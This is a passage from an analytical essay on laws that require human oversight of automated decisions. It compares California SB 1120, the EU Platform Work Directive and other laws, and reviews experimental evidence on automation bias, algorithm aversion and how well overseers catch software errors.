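California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, must make the determination after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. California already restricted such denials to licensed professionals, so the bill mainly makes clear that insurers cannot use software to get around that rule. It arguably leaves them free to automate approvals.

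The licence makes the decision easier to trace to a person. When an insurer refuses a treatment request, California law requires it to give the treating provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The profession also has a standard of care, which is the skill and diligence that a reasonable member would use. Unlike the benefits office, which can decide for itself how carefully its caseworker should read a file, an insurer cannot redefine what a competent cardiologist would check before refusing a heart operation.

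A licensing board that the insurer does not control can also discipline the professional. This gives a doctor a reason to resist an employer who wants faster denials, because the doctor could lose both the job and the right to practise anywhere in the state. Caseworkers usually need no licence, so a benefits office could not easily copy this arrangement.

It is less certain that a board will treat an insurer's decision as medical practice. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an insurer's medical director in Arizona had refused to approve a gallbladder operation that the patient's doctors recommended. The director argued that the board had no authority over an insurance decision, but the Arizona Court of Appeals held that this was a medical decision the board could review. Courts in other states do not have to follow that ruling. A patient may also find it hard to sue the reviewing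 doctor for negligence, because that doctor was not treating them.

Senate Bill 1120 sets no minimum time for each case. A doctor with 1,000 proposed denials a week would know as little about each patient as the caseworker knows about each claimant, and the licence would mostly give the doctor more to lose from getting one wrong. But California's patients can also ask the state for an independent medical review of a denial by a doctor whom the insurer did not choose. Under Colorado's act, by contrast, the organisation that made the decision also chooses the reviewer.

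### Protection for overseers in platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any equally damaging decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10(5) has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

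Article 11 requires the platform to give the worker written reasons for such a decision, without being asked, no later than the day it takes effect. The platform must also provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. The Amsterdam drivers had to go to court to find out why Uber had closed their accounts. Under Article 11, they would have had the reasons by the day the closures took effect and could have contested them from then.

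Article 10(2) of the Directive requires platforms to employ enough people for effective oversight and to give them the competence, training and authority they need, including the authority to override automated decisions. It also entitles them to protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. Sterz and colleagues found little in the AI Act about whether overseers want to do the job properly. A law cannot easily make them want to, but the Directive's protection removes one reason for them to approve every automated decision.

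A platform could still get around the protection by setting a target for cases cleared per hour and dismissing an overseer for missing it. The overseer would then have to show that the overrides were the real reason for the dismissal. The protection should not cover someone who approves every proposal without reading it, since that person is hardly exercising the function.

Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. They must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and share the results with them. Data protection authorities can enforce the rules on automated systems with fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

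In most of the EU, these rights do not yet have full effect. A directive requires governments to change their national laws, and until they do, people generally cannot enforce it against a private company. All but four countries missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive.

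The Czech government has published a draft act to implement the Platform Work Directive and expects its key provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Germany had published no draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*). Simet and Bacciarelli note that the CJEU fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late to implement a directive that protects whistle-blowers, but such a fine does not help an overseer whom a German platform has already dismissed.

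### The laws side by side

The table includes the GDPR and the AI Act for comparison. Its last column covers duties under the laws themselves and, for California, the licensing rules that Senate Bill 1120 relies on.

| Law | Position of the human | Trigger | Power over the outcome | Who answers, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In the decision, or afterwards on request | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Can change the decision | Controller, to the data protection authority and courts |
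| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseeing the system in use | High-risk system | Can override an output or stop the system | Provider and deployer, to the market surveillance authority |
| Quebec, Law 25 | After the decision, to hear the person's observations | Exclusively automated decision | Can review the decision, with no express duty to do so | Organisation, to the privacy regulator |
| Brazil, Article 20 | None required | Request to review a solely automated decision | None guaranteed, as software may carry out the review | Controller, to the data protection authority |
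| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | After the decision, on request | Adverse decision that software materially influenced | Can approve, change or override the decision | Developer and deployer, to the attorney general |
| Canada, Directive (2023 text) | At the end of the process | Impact Level III or IV | Makes the final decision | Senior official, to the department's head and the Treasury Board |
| California, Senate Bill 1120 | In the decision, as a licensed professional | Denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | Makes the decision | Insurer, to state regulators; professional, to the licensing board |
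| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | In decisions on accounts, in general oversight, and in review on request | Automated management of platform workers | Decides on suspension or termination; can override other automated decisions | Platform, to workers, national authorities and courts |

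## The argument that a required overseer secures accountability

Under most of these laws, an organisation already answers to a regulator or a court for what its software does. Supporters of oversight mandates think that somebody should also stand between the software and the claimant. Their argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Accountability for a decision needs an actor who can give reasons for it and bear the consequences if the reasons are bad.
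2. Software can do neither.
3. A person who understands a decision and can change it can do both.
4. An oversight mandate ensures that there is such a person for every decision it covers.
5. An oversight mandate therefore secures accountability for those decisions.

The argument that software cannot be held accountable is strongest on consequences, because software has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, adds that software has no legal capacity to be held accountable, and concludes that its developers and deployers must answer instead. The argument is weaker on explanation, since a language model can write fluent reasons for stopping a payment and answer questions about them, although those reasons may not match how the decision was made.

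The argument is also incomplete, because a caseworker who can give reasons and bear consequences may never have to do either. Its conclusion follows only if another rule makes the overseer answer to someone.

### The responsibility gap

The argument is partly a response to a problem that *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) described for machines that learn. Ordinarily, someone who operates a machine according to its manual is responsible for what it does, because they know from the manual what to expect. If the machine does not behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Both rules depend on the control and knowledge that moral responsibility usually requires.

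When a machine keeps learning after it is sold, there may be nobody with enough control over it to be held responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a costly missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings, so it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. But nobody else had more control over the lift. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

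In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers whether requiring a human overseer would close the gap. An expert could verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this "trivial solution" because the software was meant for places without an experienced pathologist. If every machine could have an expert controlling it, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

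This objection is too strong for the benefits office, which has caseworkers and bought the software to make them faster. Checking a proposal can take less time than deciding a claim from scratch, but the time saved shrinks as the checks become more thorough. At 24 minutes a file, the office would need ten full-time caseworkers for its 1,000 weekly proposals, so it has a financial reason to do as little checking as the law permits.

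Many of the systems that oversight mandates cover do not create a responsibility gap. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older expert systems, whose rules people can inspect and correct at any time. The provider of the benefits software could have predicted that its matching rule would sometimes confuse two people. The provider and the office had enough control to prevent the mistake but did not use it. Adding a caseworker might still prevent some errors, but it is not needed to make someone responsible.

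### Tracking and tracing

Even where there is a real gap, putting a person in it may not fill it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, proposed two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They call the conditions tracking and tracing:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
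- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and appreciates that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

The system here includes the people and procedures around the software. In the benefits office, the relevant reason is that housing support should stop only if the claimant herself earns too much. The software responds to a surname and a date of birth, which usually but not always identify the right person. If a caseworker opens the earnings record and notices somebody else's address, the system as a whole responds to whether the claimant herself earns too much. If the screen shows only "over income limit", the caseworker's approval changes nothing, and the system still fails the tracking condition.

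The tracing condition is harder to assess. The caseworker initialled the file and probably realises that people could blame them, but may not know that the software confuses people with similar details. The engineer who wrote the matching rule knows this, but may never have thought that they might have to answer to the claimant. Tracing requires the same person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so the office cannot meet the condition if the engineer has only the first and the caseworker only the second.

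The office could meet the tracing condition by teaching either the caseworker or the manager who bought the software how the matching works, since the informed person may be anywhere in the chain of design and use. The condition is therefore a good reason to want a well-informed person who accepts responsibility, but a weaker reason to want one who approves every file. It is also less demanding than the four-condition test for an accountability anchor, because it does not require the person to answer to anyone with power over them.

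### What a person can offer the claimant

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reviews the literature on human oversight and finds three claims about how it could make decisions fairer. The claims are that a human could correct bias and error, answer for harm when the software cannot, and bring empathy by noticing circumstances that the software does not take into account. The paper presents these as aims of oversight rather than proven effects.

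Their example of empathy is a teacher whose student keeps failing. Software might record only the marks, but the teacher talks to the student and learns that they have an undiagnosed condition or are looking after siblings. The teacher can then extend a deadline or set a different kind of assessment. The example also supports individual judgement, because no rule written in advance will anticipate every good reason for an exception.

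The benefits office could use the same kind of judgement. Suppose the earnings really were the claimant's, but came from a single week's work that had since ended. A caseworker with some discretion might delay the stop while checking whether she still qualified. But the teacher learned about the student's circumstances in a conversation, while the caseworker has 2.4 minutes and no contact with the claimant. Empathy can also produce unequal treatment if caseworkers are more generous to people who explain themselves well. The office would still need rules on which circumstances justify an exception.

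The argument from dignity applies even if the overseer makes no better decisions than the software. Constantino connects accountability under the AI Act with human dignity, which Recital 27 mentions in describing human agency and oversight. A claimant might reasonably feel that nobody should lose their housing support without another person considering their case, even if the software is more accurate than the caseworker. This is a good reason for somebody to consider the case, but a caseworker who approves the decision without reading it shows her none of that respect. Respecting her dignity also doesn't by itself secure accountability, because a caseworker could listen to her patiently but never have to justify the decision to anyone.

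An overseer would also give the claimant somebody to appeal to. She could say that the earnings were not hers, and a caseworker with access to the record could restore the payment that afternoon. A court might award her more, but only after she had missed several months' rent. For this purpose, the caseworker has to be reachable and able to reverse the decision, but need not have approved it.

### Whether people check more when they must answer

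An overseer could prevent errors as well as explain them if people are more careful when they expect to answer for a decision. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000).

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an earlier run of the task without any accountability condition. Eighty students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

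The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though reliable instruments contradicted them. Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Software in a benefits office could likewise improve the average decision while making caseworkers worse at noticing its mistakes.

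In the 2000 experiment, students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The kind of accountability matters, because a caseworker with a weekly target is accountable for speed, which does nothing to protect the claimant.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable.

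The result for professionals is less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline-type "glass-cockpit" pilots fly simulated scenarios, imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. Accountability may work only when people feel it, but conscientious pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots answer for safety throughout their careers, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Imposing accountability could make more difference to a caseworker whose manager has only ever asked about speed.

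*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 people on office tasks closer to the caseworker's. In the first, participants imagined working at a marketing agency and reviewed social media posts that AI had written for a clothing shop. Those with little accountability for checking the posts were more complacent and more likely to accept errors. However, the researchers told the high-accountability group to verify the posts thoroughly, as well as to submit them to a manager and justify themselves, so the instruction to verify might have produced some of the difference by itself.

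Another of their experiments compared accountability for results with accountability for following the right process. Complacent participants were less inclined to accept the AI's errors when they had to answer for results. The researchers suggest that people who answer for process may mistake following the steps for exercising judgement. A caseworker who must show only that they opened each file could make the same mistake. But it can be unfair to hold caseworkers accountable only for results when the file lacks the information they need. The caseworker's office would do better to ask whether the caseworker made a sound decision on the evidence they had, and separately whether the office gave them enough evidence.

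Few experiments have studied accountability and automation together, according to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019). In the earlier ones, the researcher was present as an authority figure, and most were probably too short to show whether the effect of accountability lasts. Wilkins told half of 40 participants that an interview would follow a computer game and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, all of them scores or choices within the game. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability caused the differences.

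Wilkins also cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before deciding and do not know who their audience will be. The caseworker knows that the audience is the manager, who wants the queue cleared. Random checks by an outside auditor would come closer to the review's conditions, but a mandate that requires only someone to approve the files does not provide for such an auditor.

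### Organisations that answer without an overseer

Accountability requires an actor, but that actor can be an organization rather than an individual. Corrêa and colleagues themselves refer to "individuals or legal entities" who can bear liability. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain its credit assessment and Uber had to pay penalties, and neither result depended on finding an employee who had approved the decision.

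Governments can be held accountable in the same way. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically compared people's benefits with their annual tax records and demanded repayment of supposed debts. According to Constantino, the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in November 2019, and the government had to return the unlawfully collected money. The court also criticised the absence of human checks. The government was therefore held accountable because it lacked an adequate overseer. But this took about three years, and repayment could not undo everything that had happened to people in the meantime.

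These cases show that software's inability to answer for itself is not enough to justify an overseer, because the organisation that uses it can give reasons and pay compensation. A defender of mandates could reply that an organisation can fully explain some decisions only if a person weighed the facts. If a claimant's support stops because her income is over a fixed limit, the office can explain the decision completely by giving the limit, the income and the source of the figures, even if no human saw the file. But if the law lets the office waive a repayment for someone who is seriously ill, the explanation should include how the office weighed the illness. If nobody weighed it, the office can only describe how its software works or invent a justification afterwards. A human decision-maker therefore matters much more for discretionary decisions than for arithmetic.

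### What a named person adds

A named person can also feel the consequences of a decision in ways an organisation may not. A public office pays compensation from its budget, and the manager who set the caseload may keep the same salary. Corrêa and colleagues note that liability is supposed to deter bad conduct as well as repair harm. Expecting to explain the error rate personally could deter the manager from understaffing the office.

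Making the caseworker answer for the decision would deter less, because the caseworker can read more carefully but cannot hire colleagues or rewrite the matching rule. Corrêa and colleagues warn that the AI Act risks putting a disproportionate burden on appointed overseers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They want providers and deployers to work out the oversight measures together before the system goes into use, and deployers to test the overseers' tasks before assigning them. They also suggest having the overseer reach an independent view before seeing the software's output. The caseworker would then have their own reasons to explain, but only if the provider designed the screen to allow this.

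Naming a senior official for each system, as Canada's Directive does, secures much of the deterrence without making that official approve individual files. It does not give the claimant a person who has considered her case, or one who can correct it quickly. That requires someone closer to the file, with the time and information to understand it. A legislature can order the office to appoint, train and authorise that person, but unless people with such training and authority actually notice when the software is wrong, the order does not ensure that they understand the decisions and can change them.

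## Whether overseers can detect and correct wrong decisions

A caseworker who can reject the software's proposals may reject correct ones as well as wrong ones. Suppose that 50 of the benefits office's 1,000 weekly proposals are wrong, and that the caseworker, with 2.4 minutes for each file, rejects 40 per cent of the wrong proposals and 4 per cent of the correct ones. The caseworker catches 20 errors and misses 30, but also rejects 38 of the 950 correct proposals. The office therefore makes 68 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if it had accepted every proposal.

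This caseworker does harm overall without being obviously bad at the job. They accept 96 per cent of correct proposals and are ten times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a correct one. But correct proposals outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so the caseworker rejects more correct proposals than wrong ones.

### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals that the caseworker rejects, and *f* the share of correct proposals that they reject by mistake. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if:

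*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and the caseworker catches 40 per cent of them, review reduces the total number of errors only if *f*, the share of correct proposals that the caseworker wrongly changes, is below about 2.1 per cent. The table shows how the total changes with the caseworker's accuracy.

| Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals rejected | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong decisions |
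|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 40% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 80% | 4% | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 80% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 29 |

Halving the number of correct decisions that caseworkers mistakenly reject helps almost as much as doubling the number of errors they catch. Training caseworkers only to be suspicious could increase both mistaken rejections and errors caught, with no overall benefit.

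Review also becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If only 1 per cent of proposals were wrong, the caseworker would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a right one for review to reduce errors. In Michigan's MIDAS system, by contrast, 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, so even rejecting them at random would have improved the results.

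The caseworker in the example rejects 58 proposals a week, an override rate of 5.8 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of those rejections are mistakes, but a court might still take the rate as a sign of active review.

Some errors are usually worse than others, but an error count weights them all equally. If the office pays someone for an extra month by mistake, it can often recover the money, whereas a claimant who wrongly loses her housing support may lose her home. If all the proposals are to stop payments, the caseworker prevents 20 wrongful stops but causes 38 wrongful payments, which is worthwhile if a wrongful stop is at least 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful payment. A legislature could reasonably think so, but it would then be defending review as protection for claimants and accepting that the office makes more mistakes.

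Reviewing only doubtful files also gives the caseworker fewer correct proposals to wrongly reject. If 100 doubtful files contained 30 of the 50 errors, the same caseworker would catch 12 errors and add about 3, leaving about 41 in total.

### Following wrong advice

The rates in this example are hypothetical, but many researchers have measured how people respond when software is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that divides the effects of automation bias into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the software did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. A caseworker who approves the claimant's wrongful stop makes a commission error.

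*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists made many commission errors by following wrong suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

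The researchers invented the suggestions, so the study tested how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs. A hospital would probably not keep software that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. But even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions, although they had the scans in front of them.

A crossover experiment with 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals found much less deference. Each clinician diagnosed the same 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. The researchers counted an error as automation bias when a clinician got the case right alone but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI diagnosis. This happened 132 times, accounting for 45.5 per cent of the 290 errors clinicians made with the AI's help.

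That percentage sounds alarming, but it is a share of a much smaller total. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2 per cent alone to 96.4 per cent with the AI. The results also make it possible to estimate the terms in the benefits office's formula:

- The AI was wrong in about 9.1 per cent of readings (*e*).
- Clinicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis still gave the right one about 67 per cent of the time (*d*).
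- Clinicians who saw a correct AI diagnosis gave a wrong one about 0.7 per cent of the time (*f*).

The clinicians were about 100 times as likely to depart from a wrong AI diagnosis as from a right one, and a ratio of ten would have been enough for review to help. The clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone. This is probably the best experimental evidence here for having a human check the software, even though the paper presents automation bias as a serious problem.

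The clinicians did not notice their own automation bias. The researchers had warned them not to rely completely on the AI, especially when it displayed low confidence. The clinicians still made more mistakes in low-confidence cases, and those interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. The awareness of automation bias that the AI Act calls for may therefore do little to help people recognise it in their own work.

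Explaining the software's output may not help either. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023), clinicians from 13 American states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Systematically biased AI models made them less accurate, and common image-based explanations did not reverse the loss. An explanation that only highlights part of an image leaves the clinician to work out whether the AI interpreted it correctly. In the benefits office, an explanation that named the wrong employer would be easier to check.

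### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject correct advice from software, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at West Point, the US Army's academy, made an initial identification and then received AI advice that sometimes contradicted it. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they switched to incorrect advice. The experiment tested only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, so it does not show how many problems people would overlook if the AI did not flag them.

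Experiments may disagree partly because they use different kinds of task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks with an answer that a person could in principle check, such as diagnosing a fault, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do, where even the best forecast is often wrong. The West Point result does not fit this pattern neatly. Still, a caseworker can check whether the earnings belong to the claimant, but not whether she will commit fraud next year.

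De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise early experiments on risk scores in criminal justice, notably by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. People who saw a score sometimes made better predictions than before, but they still did worse than the score alone. They could also use the scores in ways that widened racial disparities.

Something similar can happen when experienced staff make real decisions. At one public employment service, an algorithm recommended which jobseekers should join labour market programmes, and caseworkers could override it. Because jobseekers were assigned to caseworkers more or less at random, a researcher could compare the caseworkers' choices with what the algorithm would have done. The overrides directed places away from both the jobseekers at greatest risk of staying unemployed and those who would have benefited most. There was a case for discretion, since these are not always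 the same people, but the caseworkers did not use it well by either standard.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on professional overseers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people act as applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants added numbers in a timed task and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well applicants would do. They built a "fair" version that did not use gender or nationality, and a "generic" version that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

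In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades, and a third saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

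The professionals did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both equally often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

The discriminatory ("generic") AI affected the professionals' choices even though they ignored most of the advice. Professionals working alone had favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

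However, the experiment gave its overseers little chance to do better. They saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used, could not interview anyone, and never learned whether their choices were good. A warning that the AI might discriminate did not identify which of the 12 recommendations were wrong.

### Selective adherence

An overseer's errors can also fall more heavily on some people than on others. If a caseworker carefully checks a proposal to stop benefits when the claimant has a familiar surname, but approves it without the same care when the surname is foreign, the office's average error rate could stay the same while claimants with foreign surnames bear most of the errors. Researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits their beliefs or stereotypes.

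Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments on public sector decisions. Participants evaluated teachers using a prediction of their performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no automation bias, defined here as deferring more to the algorithm than to the expert, in any of the experiments. This does not show whether people defer too much to both, and a caseworker who trusts a mistaken prediction harms a claimant equally whether it came from an algorithm or a colleague.

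In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination. They may also be less prone to discriminate than the participants in the second experiment.

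The Joint Research Centre's results are ambiguous on the same point. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to choose candidates who matched their own preferences. But those preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups, including the one with no AI. The professionals already had these biases, and there is little sign that the AI gave them a new way to act on their biases.

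The evidence from courts is more worrying. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where racial gaps in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, people sometimes miscalculated the sentences that guidelines recommended. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were too high but, for violent offences, to follow those that were too low. Reviewers may therefore correct errors in one direction but not in the other.

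### Job counsellors in Poland and call screeners in Pennsylvania

Unlike overseers in experiments, those in real workplaces have managers, targets and face-to-face contact with the people affected. Poland's job centres show how an organisation can keep a human involved while leaving them little room to disagree. According to GISWatch, the centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. Front-line staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored every answer from 0 to 8.

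The counsellors spoke to everyone the software profiled, but the form limited what they could record. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that they had to convert open-ended replies into fixed choices. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer options so that unemployed people could not manipulate the result. This also made it harder for people to notice if the counsellor recorded the wrong answer.

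HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile afterwards, and that many people found their profile blocked them from particular kinds of help. A counsellor who disagreed with the software might have found it easier to choose different answers during the interview. Any who did would have influenced the outcome without recording an override, so a low override rate would not prove that every counsellor deferred to the software.

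The best evidence that overseers can correct wrong outputs comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Staff on its child welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" (send someone to investigate) a report of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marked a report as a mandatory screen-in if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, and a call screener then needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

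The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had displayed scores that differed from those its model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault to study what screeners did when the score was wrong, in data covering 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The screeners took the tool into account. Among reports that the model would rate as mandatory, the share they screened in rose from 58 per cent before the tool's introduction to 71 per cent afterwards. But they did not always follow it, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. They screened in 66 per cent of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake.

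That is an encouraging detection rate, but screeners also rejected 34 per cent of mandatory flags overall, so the mistaken flags did not stand out much. Not every rejection of a correct flag was an error, since screeners were supposed to consider the call itself and whether investigators had recently visited the family. Many of the score errors were also small, and a screener could hardly be expected to notice that a score of 18 should have been 17.

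The screeners did better when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. These choices also seem to have been sound, since after investigation the agency opened a case for more than half of the understated reports in this range, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The screeners were about equally likely to send an investigator when the model should have marked a report as mandatory, whatever score the tool displayed.

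These results do not show that the screeners recognised the fault. A screener who hears alarming details on a call will send an investigator despite a low score, whether or not the score is wrong. The child gets the same response either way, but screeners who don't recognise the fault can compensate for it for months without anyone in the organisation learning that the tool needs repair.

### What separates success from failure

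Access to independent information is probably the most important difference between the overseers who did well and those who did not. The Allegheny screeners had the call and could look up the family's records, including correct entries that the tool had read as zeros. The clinicians had the scans and the patients' histories. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no information beyond what the AI had, so they could weigh the facts differently but could not discover that one was wrong.

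The radiologists show that having the information is not enough if people don't use it, and people may look less carefully once they have seen an answer. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI in hiring, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they checked the AI's output. This supports Corrêa and colleagues' suggestion that overseers form their own view before they see the software's output.

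Overseers need time to verify decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure strengthened the influence of AI advice on final judgements. The time needed depends on the case. The clinicians averaged 9.4 seconds per knee scan with the AI's help and still did well, but tracing an earnings record to the right person could take far longer than 2.4 minutes.

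Overseers who have too little time may also use it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants still tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors, but the arithmetic for the benefits office suggests that they could.

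Experience can also help overseers, although it does not always reduce both kinds of error. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners did. In the knee study, the odds of being influenced by the AI were nearly five times as high for clinicians without specialist training as for experts. The clinicians without this training also gained the most from the AI, because they had made more mistakes on their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that more experienced professionals relied less on the AI, and warned that they might therefore underuse correct advice. An expert caseworker might catch more wrong proposals but also reject more right ones.

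Overseers can learn the right balance only if they find out how their decisions turned out. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they received no such feedback. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Claimants may complain when they wrongly lose their payments, but rarely when they wrongly keep them. A caseworker would therefore hear about missed errors but almost never about mistaken rejections, and could come to believe that rejecting more proposals is always safer.

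But overseers are less likely to reject a decision when doing so is difficult. In Poland, rules constrained counsellors who wanted to change a profile. In Allegheny County, screeners needed only a supervisor's approval, and they rejected a third of the mandatory flags. Some difficulty can be useful if it discourages careless rejections more than justified ones. Colleagues and superiors can also discourage disagreement without any formal rule. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Such overseers may correct errors that embarrass their employer but leave those that save it money.

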